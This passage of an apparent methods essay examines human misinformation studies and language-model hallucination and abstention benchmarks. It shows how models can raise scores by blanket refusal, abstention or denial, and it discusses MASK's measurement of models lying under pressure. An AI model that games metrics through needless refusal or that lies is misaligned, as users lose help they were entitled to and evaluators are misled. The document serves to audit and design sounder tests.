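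That analysis also has a weakness. Its main comparison included only 729 people who had received inoculation alone, according to the supplement by Sun and colleagues. To turn ratings into true/false verdicts, the researchers treated midpoint answers as missing, then dropped participants with missing answers, losing 28% of participants overall. The rule probably affected inoculation studies more than most, because they usually use a seven-point scale, which has a midpoint.

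The disagreement remains unresolved. Simchon and colleagues have far more data on inoculation, but the independent experiments mostly suggest that it makes people more doubtful. An earlier meta-analysis also credited inoculation with better discernment, but Loughnan, van Stekelenburg and colleagues (2025) raised serious concerns about its methods in *Concerns Regarding the Methodology of a Psychological Inoculation Meta-Analysis on Misinformation*. In *How effective are interventions designed to help people detect misinformation?*, Altay and Pfänder preregistered a further analysis of individual answers that will estimate discernment and bias separately for each experiment.

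### Payment and practice with feedback

In the analysis by Sun and colleagues, only financial incentives raised discernment, and they did not move the cutoff. Since being paid doesn't teach people facts, the participants presumably knew more than their unpaid answers showed.

Practice with feedback has had mixed results. Leder, Schellinger and colleagues (2024), in *Feedback Exercises Boost Discernment of Misinformation for Gamified Inoculation Interventions*, acknowledged that inoculation games might affect how people judge real news, and added feedback exercises to the games. In one experiment with 2,558 people, discernment rose by 0.06 standard deviations among those who played *Bad News* and did the exercises, but not among those who only played. The exercises also seem to have limited the rise in skepticism, which was 0.16 with them and 0.35 without them. In another experiment, with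 882 people and no control group, discernment rose by 0.19 and skepticism fell slightly.

Seabrooke and colleagues call these gains in discernment negligible, but they also suggest why practice might work better than the game alone. *Bad News* teaches people to spot misinformation and spends little time on recognising true news. Some of the tricks it warns about, such as polarising language, also appear in reputable newspapers. Practice on both true and false headlines could teach people differences that aren't covered by a list of tricks.

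Practice in telling true headlines from fake ones has not reliably improved people's ability to do so thus far. Modirrousta-Galian, Higham and Seabrooke (2023) gave some of their 282 participants this practice, either as a game or as a plain exercise. Those participants did no better on a final test than people who had played *Bad News* or had done nothing beforehand. Similar training has markedly improved people's ability to tell real images from AI-generated ones, perhaps because the visual differences are more consistent.

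### When most of the news is true

An intervention that only makes people more skeptical can still do some good, but whether the good outweighs the harm depends partly on the base rate, the share of items that are true. Most people see far more true news than false, whereas the Indian study used three false headlines for every true one.

If 95 of every 100 items are true and an intervention lowers acceptance of true and false items alike by 10 percentage points, people lose an average of 9.5 true beliefs and 0.5 false ones per 100 items. Each false belief would have to do 19 times as much harm as the loss of a true one for the intervention's benefit to equal its harm.

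A more selective intervention breaks even at a smaller ratio. The American fact-check lowered ratings by 0.35 points for false claims and 0.11 for true ones, so it would break even at a ratio of about 6 if beliefs changed in the same proportion as ratings. One version of the news coverage lowered ratings by 0.14 points for false claims and 0.13 for true ones, and would break even at about 17.

Signal detection theory also gives the best cutoff for a judge with a known d′. If R is the harm of believing a falsehood divided by the harm of rejecting a truth, and there are 19 true items for each false one, the best cutoff is c = ln(R/19)/d′. For a d′ of 1.5:

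| Relative harm of believing a falsehood (R) | Best c | True items accepted | False items accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.96 | 99.7% | 89% |
| 5 | −0.89 | 95% | 56% |
| 19 | 0 | 77% | 23% |
| 100 | +1.11 | 36% | 3% |

When believing a falsehood and rejecting a truth are equally harmful, the judge should accept almost everything, because even most doubtful-looking items are true. A neutral cutoff is best only when believing a falsehood is 19 times as harmful as rejecting a truth, and skepticism makes sense only when the ratio is higher than that.

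Some false beliefs are so harmful that preventing one could justify a great deal of needless doubt about ordinary news. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, for example, poisonings surged in Iran, where some people believed that drinking alcohol disinfectant could prevent or treat the disease. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham give an example in which rejecting the truth is more harmful than believing a falsehood. They argue that people who reject the evidence for COVID-19 vaccines do more harm than people who believe that 5G phone masts cause the disease, because refusing a vaccine endangers lives, while the belief about masts mostly leads to vandalism.

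Both examples suggest that the harm depends more on the subject than on the type of error. Rejecting the truth that vaccines work is, in practice, close to believing that they don't. This is a good argument for strict standards of evidence on medical claims, but a weak one for making people doubt all news equally.

The base rate of true claims also depends on who is asking. It might be 95% in a typical news diet, but people often take a claim to a fact-checker or a chatbot because they already doubt it. If half of those claims are false, and accepting a false claim is as harmful as rejecting a true one, a uniform drop in acceptance prevents as much harm as it causes.

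### From people to language models

Much of the experimental design also applies to tests of language models. If the true claims are too famous, a model can become much more skeptical without rejecting any of them, as may have happened with the online *Bad News* players. If an evaluator uses different claims before and after changing a model, one set may be easier. Evaluators can avoid this problem more easily with models than with people, because they can test both versions on the same claims in fresh sessions that retain no memory of an earlier test.

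Myside bias is harder to test in a model, since a model has no party membership to compare with the claims. An evaluator could instead tell the model what the user believes, then check whether its cutoff is laxer for claims that agree with the user. The sizes of the human effects do not apply to models, so a lean of 0.32 among newspaper readers and survey participants cannot be used to predict how skeptical a particular model will be.

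These studies also offer little guidance on abstention, because participants usually have to rate every headline and are not scored on when they decline to judge. A midpoint rating may mean that someone is unsure or that the headline seems half true, so the midpoint answers that Sun and colleagues set aside cannot simply be counted as abstentions.

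## Checking whether a benchmark rewards refusing or denying everything

A benchmark for language models can have the same flaw as the early studies of *Bad News*, because its score may rise when a model merely refuses or denies more. Evaluators can check for this before testing any model, since the scoring rule alone determines the score for giving the same response to every question.

### The audit

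The audit has four steps:

1. Write down what each possible response earns: a correct answer, a wrong answer, an abstention and, if the test includes claims or premises, a denial. If the score is a rate, write down its denominator too.
2. Compute the score of each constant strategy, such as always answering "I don't know" or always answering "that is false".
3. Compare those scores with the published scores of real models.
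4. If a constant strategy does well, look for a second number that would expose it, and check whether the benchmark reports that number alongside the first.

Few models refuse or deny everything, but a milder version of the check applies to all of them. The evaluator takes a model's graded answers, replaces a random half with "I don't know" and recomputes the score. Random replacement adds no discernment, so if the score improves, the benchmark rewards blanket refusal.

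Suppose a model answers 100 questions, 30 correctly and 70 wrongly. If a random half of its answers are replaced with abstentions, it has about 15 correct answers, 35 wrong ones and 50 abstentions. The model appears to improve because its errors fall from 70% of all questions to 35%, but its accuracy also halves, and the share of its attempts that are correct is still 30%.

### TruthfulQA and SimpleQA

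TruthfulQA, which Lin, Hilton and Evans published in 2021, contains 817 questions that people often get wrong because of a common misconception. Its designers wanted to measure how often models state falsehoods, so they counted an answer as truthful if it didn't state one. By that definition "I have no comment" is truthful, and a model that always gave that answer would score 100%, so they added a separate score for whether an answer is informative.

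The best version of GPT-3, OpenAI's leading model at the time, gave truthful answers to 58% of the questions, but only 21% of its answers were both truthful and informative. Another 37% avoided falsehood but told the user little. A human participant scored 94% on truthfulness and 87% on the combined measure. A model that refused every question would have beaten the human on truthfulness but scored zero on the combined measure.

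SimpleQA, which OpenAI released in 2024, has short factual questions with one correct answer each. A grader marks each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. OpenAI's researchers reported accuracy across all questions and the share of attempts that were correct, which they compared to recall and precision in a search engine. A model that answered one question correctly and declined the other 4,325 would score 100% on the second measure. To get a single number, the researchers combined the two measures in an F-score, the harmonic mean, which equals twice the number of correct answers divided by the number of questions plus the number of attempts. The model that answered one question would have an F-score of about 0.05%, and a model that declined everything would get zero.

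In OpenAI's later results, the ranking of o4-mini and gpt-5-thinking-mini depends on the measure. As the first section showed, o4-mini has slightly higher accuracy. But gpt-5-thinking-mini was right on 46% of the questions it attempted, compared with 24% for o4-mini, and its F-score is also higher, at 30% against 24%. The F-score can still encourage some guessing, which a later section discusses along with the choice of penalties.

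### AA-Omniscience

AA-Omniscience, from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, penalises wrong answers directly. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, described the original set of 6,000 difficult questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Models answer without web search, and the prompt tells them to answer only if they are confident. A grading model then marks each response as correct (C), partially correct (P), incorrect (I) or not attempted (A). Version 1.1, released in October 2026, has 3,000 questions and keeps the three main measures:

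accuracy = C / (C + P + I + A)

hallucination rate = I / (P + I + A)

net score = 100 × (C − I) / (C + P + I + A)

Jackson and colleagues leave correct answers out of the hallucination rate's denominator to show how likely a model is to give a wrong answer when it can't give the right one. The net score subtracts as much for an error as it adds for a correct answer, to reflect how useful a model would be in practice.

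A model that always abstains gets an accuracy of 0%, a perfect hallucination rate of 0% and a net score of 0. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that a score of 0 would have ranked fourth among the 36 models they tested. They consider such models rare, since the most cautious one they tested attempted 42% of the questions and the next most cautious 65%.

The milder check shows that a model can gain without refusing everything. Withholding a random half of a model's answers halves its net score on average, which moves a negative score up towards zero. Only three of the 36 models scored above zero, so almost all the others would have gained by refusing at random. Random refusal also lowers the hallucination rate of any model that makes errors, however good the model is.

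The best models have since scored well above zero. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* leaderboard, which dates from before the release of Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, a different model led on each measure. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, 54, followed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, 4%.

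Any two of the three measures determine the third, because the net score, as a proportion, equals accuracy − hallucination rate × (1 − accuracy). Fable 5.1 must therefore have answered about 22% of the questions wrongly, which makes its hallucination rate about 69%. Carbon's hallucination rate was 11%, so its accuracy was about 59%, and it answered only about 5% of the questions wrongly. Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, but its accuracy cannot have been much above 49%, or its net score would have been among the top three.

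### A small model with almost no hallucinations

MiniCPM5-1B, a model with only one billion parameters from the Chinese lab OpenBMB, came very close to always refusing. It had the lowest hallucination rate, 1%, on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard from about September 2026, before version 1.1. The next lowest rate was 12%.

Artificial Analysis reported in *OpenBMB has released MiniCPM5-1B (Non-reasoning), the leading 1B open-weights model* (2026) that the model had a net score of −1 and declined the vast majority of questions. Together, these results imply an accuracy of no more than about 1%. Artificial Analysis called abstaining "the more honest posture", with some reason, since models of similar size that guessed had net scores between −70 and −89. But a model that declines nearly everything and gets almost nothing right has not shown that it can tell what it knows from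 what it doesn't.

The ranking misled at least one reader. On the model's download page, a user asked why the model was beating the leading ones and called it almost the ideal engine for retrieving knowledge. A reply, apparently from OpenBMB, explained that a small model can get a high non-hallucination rate by frequently refusing, and advised reading the rate together with accuracy and the share of questions answered, as in the fourth step of the audit.

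OpenBMB's later model, MiniCPM5-2B, looks better on those extra numbers. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that it attempted 29% of the questions and answered 8% of all the questions correctly, for a net score of −12, so it was right on about 28% of its attempts. Qwen3.5 9B, an Alibaba model roughly four times its size, had an accuracy of 16% and a net score of −53, so it attempted at least 85% of the questions and was right on at most 19% of them.

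If the questions MiniCPM5-2B answered were a random sample, it could have answered about 28% of the whole set correctly, far more than the larger Qwen model did. More likely, it mostly declined questions it would have got wrong. MiniCPM5-1B answered too few questions for the same calculation.

### What refusing adds to an overall ranking

Many people see a hallucination rate only as part of a combined score. Version 5.0.1 of Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, for example, is a weighted average of nine evaluations. According to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, accuracy on AA-Omniscience counts for 10% of the index, and the non-hallucination rate (100% minus the hallucination rate) counts for another 5%.

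A model that always refused would get all 5 of the 100 points available for not hallucinating, and presumably no others. A model with Qwen3.5 9B's accuracy and net score would get only about 2.5 points from the accuracy and hallucination parts combined, with 1.6 for accuracy and 0.9 for not hallucinating. It would therefore score lower on these two parts than the model that always refused, despite answering about one question in six correctly.

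The reward for refusing used to be larger. According to VentureBeat, accuracy and hallucination rate each counted for 6.25% of version 4 of the index. If those weights still applied in May 2026, about 6.2 of MiniCPM5-1B's 17.9 index points came from not hallucinating. Its predecessor, MiniCPM-V 4.6 1.3B, had a net score of −85 on AA-Omniscience, so its hallucination rate was at least about 85% and it got no more than about 1 point this way. That difference of a little over 5 points is about as large as MiniCPM5-1B's total lead over its predecessor, which Artificial Analysis described as an increase in intelligence.

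Another part of the current index, AutomationBench-AA, avoids the problem. It tests agents on office tasks and scores each task by the share of objectives the agent completes, or zero if the agent breaks one of the task's rules. An agent that does nothing breaks no rules but still scores zero, because it completes no objectives.

### Credit for abstaining

*KGHaluBench* rewards models for abstaining. Each question asks for an overview of one entity, including three specific facts. A model earns one point for each correct fact, one point in total if it abstains, and none if it describes the wrong entity. The paper justifies the point for abstaining as partial credit for appropriately expressing uncertainty, but a model gets it whether or not it could have answered.

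A model that always abstained would earn 33% of the available points before the benchmark adjusts for question difficulty. That is higher than the scores of six of the 25 models in the paper. All six are openly downloadable, and one has 72 billion parameters.

Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, which the first section compared, show how the credit affects real scores. The last two rows of this table separate the points for abstaining from the rest, without adjusting for difficulty.

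| | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Description matched the entity | 38.8% | 38.8% |
| Abstained | 31.2% | 2.5% |
| Hallucinated, share of all questions | 30.0% | 58.7% |
| Hallucinated, share of attempted questions | 43.6% | 60.2% |
| Weighted accuracy | 28.9% | 19.5% |
| Of which, credit for abstaining | 10.4 | 0.8 |
| Of which, correct facts | 18.5 | 18.7 |

Calculating the hallucination rate over attempted questions instead of all questions cuts the gap between the two models from 29 points to 17. The gap in weighted accuracy, more than nine points, comes entirely from the credit for abstaining, since the models supplied almost the same number of correct facts.

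Among larger models, the credit can reverse a ranking. GPT-5-mini, which abstained on about half of the questions, scored 49.6%, and GPT-4.1-mini, which almost never abstained, scored 48.1%. Without the credit, GPT-5-mini would score about 33% and GPT-4.1-mini about 48%. An evaluator may reasonably prefer the model that abstains, but its higher "accuracy" does not mean that it supplied more facts. *KGHaluBench* warns that abstaining too often can severely limit a model's usefulness, and it publishes each model's abstention rate, so readers can subtract the credit.

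*Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* includes a stress test that gives credit only for abstaining. It takes 100 questions from TruthfulQA, supplies no supporting text and counts any answer as a hallucination, even a true one. A program that printed "ABSTAIN" every time would therefore get full marks. Without an instruction to abstain, three OpenAI models answered every question, which gave them a hallucination rate of 100%. When the prompt told them to abstain if the evidence was insufficient, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini abstained on all 100 questions and GPT-3.5-turbo on 62. The paper presents this only as a test of whether a system abstains when it should.

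The paper's main test has 50 items, 10 of them answerable. Accuracy includes correct abstentions, so always abstaining would score 80%. Without any instruction to abstain, the three models scored between 50% and 70%. An automatic filter that blocked poorly supported answers raised their scores to between 76% and 82%, about the same as constant refusal. Unlike constant refusal, the filter never blocked an answer to an answerable question. But with only 10 such questions, each wrongful abstention changes the rate of wrongful abstentions by 10 percentage points.

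### Tests built on false claims and lies

A model that always answers "that is false" does badly on most question-answering tests, because it doesn't give the name or date that the question asks for. On AA-Omniscience, it would presumably get a net score of −100. It does much better on tests built on false claims, such as NewsGuard's audits of chatbots.

In NewsGuard's test, a chatbot can repeat a false claim, debunk it or give no response. In August 2024, the ten chatbots tested repeated false claims 18% of the time and gave no response 31% of the time, so they debunked the other 51%. A year later, they repeated false claims 35% of the time and always responded, so they debunked 65%. NewsGuard blamed the rise in falsehoods on web searches that led chatbots to unreliable sources.

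The chatbots repeated almost twice as many falsehoods in the later audit as in 2024, but they also debunked more claims. Excluding non-responses, the falsehood rate rose less sharply, from 26% to 35%. If the chatbots otherwise behaved as before, the 31 percentage points of non-responses in 2024 became 17 points of falsehoods and 14 of debunks, which would mean that slightly more than half of the refusals were on claims the chatbots would have got wrong. This is only a rough indication, because the two audits used different false claims.

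NewsGuard's audit tests only false claims because its purpose is to measure how often chatbots spread falsehoods. A chatbot that refused every prompt would repeat no falsehoods, but its non-response rate would reveal the refusals. If a chatbot instead denied every claim, it would debunk 100% of them, and nothing in the audit would show that it denies true claims too.

The MASK benchmark, which Ren, Agarwal and colleagues published in 2025, measures lying. It uses a neutral question to find out what a model believes, then pressures the model to say something else, for example by giving it the role of a company's spokesperson. If the model's statement contradicts its belief, MASK counts it as a lie. An evasive reply doesn't count as a lie, because it asserts nothing the model believes to be false. A model that always evades therefore gets a perfect score on a leaderboard that reports honesty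 as 100% minus the share of lies.

Ren and colleagues designed MASK to separate honesty from knowledge, since a model can sincerely state something false. A model that always refused would be easy to detect because it would score zero on the share of replies that are openly honest rather than evasive. Constant denial is harder to detect. A model that called every proposition false, with or without pressure, would never contradict itself and would appear honest. MASK also scores accuracy by comparing models' beliefs with the facts, which would reveal the problem as long as enough of the propositions are true.

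### Long answers

A model that writes biographies or explanations can avoid errors by saying less, without declining any questions. FActScore, a method that Min, Krishna and colleagues published in 2023, measures factual precision. Because a long answer can mix true and false statements, the method breaks it into short factual statements and calculates the share that a source such as Wikipedia supports. Min and colleagues acknowledged that FActScore does not measure recall, the share of relevant facts that the answer includes, so a model that abstains often or writes very little can get a higher score.

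Recall is harder to measure because nobody has a complete list of the facts that belong in an open-ended answer. In *Long-form factuality in large language models* (2024), Wei, Yang and colleagues instead used a number, K, to represent how many supported facts a user would want. Recall is the number of supported facts divided by K, capped at 100%, and the final score, F1@K, is the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

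Suppose K is 64. One model gives five facts, all supported. Another gives 60, of which 50 are supported.

| | Five facts | Sixty facts |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 100% | 83% |
| Recall with K = 64 | 8% | 78% |
| F1@64 | 14% | 81% |

The brief model scores 17 points higher on precision alone but 66 points lower on F1@64, which gives an empty answer zero. The result depends on K, however, and a model can raise its recall by adding true but trivial facts. A high K also penalises short answers even when users want them.

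*KGHaluBench* avoids choosing K by naming the three facts that the answer must include. Padding an answer then doesn't raise its score, and leaving a fact out lowers the score as much as getting it wrong. But the benchmark's fact-level hallucination rate includes omissions, so a model that leaves out a birthplace counts as having hallucinated it. An evaluator who wants to know whether a model invents facts or leaves them out would need to record the two separately.

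### Results for always abstaining

| Measure | Score for always abstaining | Real models or people | Number that exposes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, truthful answers | 100% | Best GPT-3 58%, human 94% | Truthful and informative answers: 0% |
| SimpleQA, correct share of attempts | Undefined (no attempts) | gpt-5-thinking-mini 46% | Accuracy and F-score: 0% |
| AA-Omniscience v1.1, hallucination rate | 0% | Lowest 4% | Accuracy: 0% |
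| AA-Omniscience v1.1, net score | 0 | Highest 54 | Accuracy: 0% |
| Intelligence Index v5.0.1, AA-Omniscience part | 5 of 15 points | About 2.5 with Qwen3.5 9B's earlier results | Accuracy part: 0 of 10 points |
| *KGHaluBench*, accuracy before adjustment | 33% | Six of 25 models scored lower | Correct facts: 0 |
| Stress test of 100 questions | 100% | 0% without instructions to abstain | None in the test itself |
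| Test of 50 items, accuracy | 80% | 50–70% without instructions to abstain | Accuracy on the 10 answerable items: 0% |
| NewsGuard, false claims repeated | 0% | 35% in August 2025 | Non-response rate: 100% |
| MASK, 100% minus lies | 100% | Varies by model | Openly honest replies: 0% |
| FActScore, precision | Undefined (no facts) | Varies by model | Share of questions answered: 0% |
| F1@K | 0% | Varies by model | Not needed |

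## Building a test set that exposes blanket doubt

An evaluator can stop constant refusal or denial from scoring well by pairing every kind of item with an opposite that differs from it only in the facts.

| Item | Its opposite | Error that only the opposite reveals |
|---|---|---|
| False claim | True claim on the same subject | Rejecting a truth |
| Unanswerable question | The same question with the missing fact restored | Declining a question the model could answer |
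| Invented term | Rare but real term | Denying that a real thing exists |
| Question with a false premise | Question with a surprising but true premise | Challenging a sound question |

### Making close pairs

The closest pairs of true and false statements differ in a single detail. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026), a study of how models respond to mistaken users, turned multiple-choice questions into statements by filling in each option. "Beijing is the capital of" yields one true statement and three false ones in almost the same words. A model that always answers "false" scores 75% on such a set, so an evaluator might keep only one of the three false statements for each question.

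*Load-Bearing Context* (2026) creates unanswerable questions by deleting one piece of context from a solvable puzzle. *Recognition-Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* (2026) uses 800 pairs of questions. Both questions in a pair are about the same Wikipedia paragraph, but only one can be answered from it. The paper takes at most three pairs from any article so that no subject dominates.

Deleting facts tests only one kind of error, however. *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (Madiraju, 2026) gives the example of a model that, when asked how many settlements the Normans controlled, replies that the number isn't in the passage. When told that they controlled 12 settlements of 400 inhabitants each and asked for the total population, it calculates 4,800. On school mathematics problems, four models flagged an unsupported premise 8 to 30 percentage points less often when they could use it in a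 calculation. Madiraju acknowledges that the models may have been reasoning from what the user supplied, since they weren't instructed to reject premises. A test should therefore include both missing facts and false ones, and the prompt should make clear whether the model is expected to check premises.

Some of the true premises need to be surprising, because otherwise a model that rejects anything unusual will look discerning. In *Detecting and Explaining Fake News Short Videos with Multimodal Content* (2026), a model classified a video of a real construction accident as fake on the grounds that the injury was "highly improbable".

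### How a mismatch lets a model score by style

SelfAware, a benchmark of answerable and unanswerable questions, draws the two kinds from different sources. In *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, Wagner (2026) found that a simple classifier with no factual knowledge could separate them with an AUC of 0.87, using only which words each question contained. Under the equal-variance assumptions described earlier, that corresponds to a d′ of about 1.6, as good as Models A and B.

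On CREPE, where both kinds are real questions from the same Reddit forum, the same method reached only 0.59, or a d′ of about 0.3. Classifiers that read models' internal states also dropped from 0.97–0.99 to about 0.7 on CREPE. Much of the apparent ability to recognise unanswerable questions may therefore have come from how SelfAware was built.

Differences in topic can also distort a test's results. *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?* (2026) found that DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.2 called genuine entertainment stories fake more often than genuine hard news, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash showed no such difference. Rewriting the stories in a hard-news style had little consistent effect. If a test took its false claims from celebrity gossip and its true ones from politics, a model's bias against entertainment news would look like discernment.

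Before running any language model, an evaluator can train a classifier that uses only the frequency of each word on part of the test set and test it on the rest, keeping both members of each pair in the same part. An AUC well above 0.5 means that wording alone predicts the answers better than chance. Length deserves a separate check because deleting context to make a question unanswerable always makes that version shorter.

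### PhantomBench and invented terms

Jung and Gonen (2026) built the largest test of this kind, *PHANTOMBENCH*, with 62,411 invented concepts. They made new terms by swapping words or parts of words, turning "nuclear chemistry" into "entermolecule chemistry", and new names by recombining real ones, as in "Battle for Wagner". They discarded any candidate that appeared in a collection of 3.4 billion documents, which removed 28% of them. Models then had to say whether each concept existed, what it meant, and when and where it originated or took place.

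The hallucination rate is the share of responses that are not abstentions, since anything a model says about an invented concept as if it were real must be made up. Pointing out a problem with the question also counts as abstaining, so a model that always answers "I don't know" or always answers "that doesn't exist" gets a perfect 0%. Of the six models that Jung and Gonen ran on the full set, Llama 3.1 8B had the lowest rate (7.3%) and Gemma 3 12B had the highest (73.3%).

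They asked the models the same questions about real concepts to see whether low rates reflected discernment. Many models abstained much more on invented concepts than on common ones. But the three that abstained most on invented concepts (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Qwen 3 8B) also tended to abstain more on real ones, so part of their success may have come from general caution. This fits Llama's frequent abstentions on *KGHaluBench*.

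Jung and Gonen also compared abstention rates across 64 combinations of model, question type and concept type. Rates for invented concepts correlated more strongly with rates for rare real concepts (0.78) than with rates for common ones (0.31). Rare concepts appeared at most 15 times in the document collection, and common ones at least 500 times. They conclude that invented concepts can stand in for rare ones in studies of how models handle unfamiliar material. The result also suggests that models often can't tell invented concepts from real ones they have barely encountered.

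Common concepts are an imperfect comparison because they are so famous that a model can recognise them while still doubting everything obscure. Rare concepts are a closer match, but a model that declines to explain one may not know it. A model may also reasonably abstain when asked for a date or place that doesn't apply to a real concept. An evaluator should include both kinds of real concept and ask only questions that have answers.

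The invented names may also not match the real ones in plausibility. Two raters found no significant difference between invented and rare terms, but the comparison included only 10 rare terms. They rated invented names of events and places as less specific than real ones, at 2.6 against 3.6 out of 5. Models hallucinated somewhat more about invented concepts that resembled real ones, so unconvincing inventions make a test easier.

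### AbstentionBench and the need for precision

Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, combined 20 datasets with more than 35,000 questions. They cover six scenarios in which a model should abstain:

- Nobody knows the answer.
- The question has a false premise.
- The model's information may be out of date.
- The answer depends on personal opinion.
- The context lacks a necessary fact, as when someone asks how much of a drug to give a dog without stating its weight.
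- The user's intention is unclear.

The benchmark also contains answerable questions. Recall is the share of questions calling for abstention on which the model abstains, so a model that always abstains gets 100%. Precision is the share of the model's abstentions that were appropriate, so it falls when the model abstains on answerable questions. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) sampled 8,220 questions from the benchmark, of which 44.7% were unanswerable. A model that abstained on every question in that sample would have a precision of 44.7%.

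F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, can give the same score to a model that always abstains and one that abstains selectively. On that sample, constant abstention would score 62%, and so would a model that abstained on 46% of the unanswerable questions and was right 95% of the times it abstained. Precision also changes with the share of unanswerable questions, even if the model's behaviour doesn't. Evaluators should report recall alongside the share of answerable questions that the model declines, which doesn't depend on this mix.

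Kirichenko and colleagues found precision close to 100% on most datasets, so they concentrated on recall. That was reasonable because the models they tested seldom abstained too much. Among these models, extra training in reasoning reduced abstention by 24% on average. But the models date from 2024 and early 2025, and later ones may have lower precision, especially any that developers have trained to abstain.

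Another difficulty is that the benchmark labels questions only as answerable or unanswerable. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* points out that a very hard mathematics problem counts as answerable even if the model can't solve it, so an honest "I don't know" counts as an error. Evaluators can deal with this by first recording how the model answers when it isn't encouraged to abstain.

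In *Dissociating Answerability from Extraction in LLM Question Answering over Radiology Reports* (2026), adding an example of an unanswerable question to the prompt led 13 models to decline 272 answerable questions they had previously answered. Their earlier answers to those questions averaged 0.70 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match with the reference, compared with 0.75 for the questions they continued to answer. The difference was not statistically significant, so the example seems to have made the models more cautious without making them much better at choosing what to decline.

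### Events after the training cutoff

Doubt is easiest to mistake for knowledge when a claim concerns events after a model's training cutoff. *One Fabrication Is Enough* (2026) gave four models news from after their cutoffs and no way to check it. The models suspected 98% of the fabricated articles, but also 46% of the genuine ones. These rates give a d′ of about 2.1 and a c of about +1, so the paper's conclusion that models can't tell the two apart is too strong. The models may have noticed something in the writing of the fabricated articles.

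The right response depends on whether the model can search the web:

| Claim | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| True event after the cutoff | Neither confirm nor deny, and suggest searching | Search, then confirm |
| Plausible invented event after the cutoff | Neither confirm nor deny, and suggest searching | Search, then say that sources contradict it or don't support it |
| Well-known event before the cutoff | Confirm | Confirm |
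| Claim that general knowledge refutes | Reject | Reject |

Without search, a model that always says it can't verify a claim gets the top two rows right, so the test needs the bottom two to expose it. With search, failing to confirm a widely reported event is an error, as when ChatGPT failed to confirm Maduro's capture.

Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gives the model much the same instruction for chats without search, which is to neither confirm nor deny later claims that it can't verify. (Anthropic doesn't publish the versions used when search is on, according to its *System prompts*.) Developers can also correct individual denials. Willison's *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7* (2026) explains that the prompt for Claude Opus 4.6 stated that Donald Trump was president because the model would otherwise deny it. Anthropic later added a notice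 about its suspension of two models in June 2026 so that Claude wouldn't deny that either. Such notices help users, but a test that relies on a few famous events might measure only the effect of the notices.

Evaluators need to take care when choosing events that a model doesn't know about. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that models may know about events up to a few months after their stated cutoff. It is safer to use events from after the model's release, provided nobody has since updated the system prompt. *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (2025) adds that a claim published after the cutoff may concern an earlier event, so evaluators should use the date of the event, not the date of the claim.

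Even then, the false claims may be too easy. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026) asked a model about 20 events and kept the eight that the model didn't know about. The model could still refute 122 of the 240 false claims about those events from general knowledge, such as the fact that the World Economic Forum doesn't implant microchips. General knowledge is much less likely to prove a true claim about an unknown event, so the false claims in such a set are easier to judge than the true ones.

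### Choosing the share of true items

Fact-checkers' archives are a convenient source of claims but contain few true ones. The PolitiFact data in *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) include 1,758 false claims and 67 true ones, plus 334 rated mostly false or mostly true. *CAAFC* (2026), which describes an automatic fact-checker, tested it on 196 recent claims, of which 182 were false, eight true and six unverifiable. The fact-checker labelled about 91% correctly, while calling every claim false would have scored 93%. It accepted six of the eight true claims, but with so few true claims, the 95% confidence interval for that rate is about 41% to 93%.

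A balanced set gives a much better estimate of H for the same total number of claims. It doesn't show how many errors of each kind a model would make in use, but the evaluator can calculate that by weighting the results. If 950 of every 1,000 claims are true, the cautious Model A would reject 380 true claims and accept five false ones. Model B would reject about 143 true claims and accept 15 false ones. This assumes that H and F stay the same when the share of true claims changes, an assumption worth checking on a smaller set with a realistic share.

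A model tuned on a benchmark with equal numbers of true and false claims may also learn to call about half of them false, which would hide its usual bias. If it has learned that exactly one claim in each pair is true, and both appear in the same session, it can work out the second answer from the first. Evaluators can reduce these risks by presenting each claim in a fresh session, varying the share of false claims between versions of the test and keeping some versions private.

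### Contested and changing labels

Some claims are hard to label true or false because fact-checkers rate them "mostly true" or experts disagree about them. At least two people should label each claim independently, and disputed claims should be left out when calculating d′ and c and reported separately. A model that expresses uncertainty about a disputed claim may be giving the best answer.

Other labels become wrong as newer models are released. For questions about changing facts, AbstentionBench compares versions of a dataset from October and December 2024, and if the answer changed between them, it labels the question as one the model should decline to answer. A newer model that learned the later answer should give it, so the evaluator has to update the label for each model. Invented terms can also turn out to be real. Jung and Gonen checked 2,260 of theirs with a web search, which flagged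 4.6% as existing, although removing those hardly changed the results.

Wrong labels make every model look less discerning. If 5% of the "true" labels and 5% of the "false" labels are wrong, a perfect model gets an H of 95% and an F of 5%, which limits its d′ to 3.3. Model A's d′ would fall from 1.53 to 1.34.

### Errors by the grader

A model used to grade responses has its own discernment and bias. AbstentionBench uses a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, to decide whether each response is an abstention, and it agreed with human labels 88% of the time. Two larger models were about as accurate, at 88% and 89%, but they caught only 75% and 77% of abstentions, compared with 83% for the small model, and raised fewer false alarms.

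The published figures imply that the small model also counts about 9% of ordinary answers as abstentions. A model that never abstained would appear to do so 9% of the time, and one that always abstained would appear to do so 83% of the time. The gap between any two models would shrink by about a quarter. If these error rates apply to the model under test, the evaluator can correct for them:

true abstention rate = (measured rate − 0.09) / 0.74

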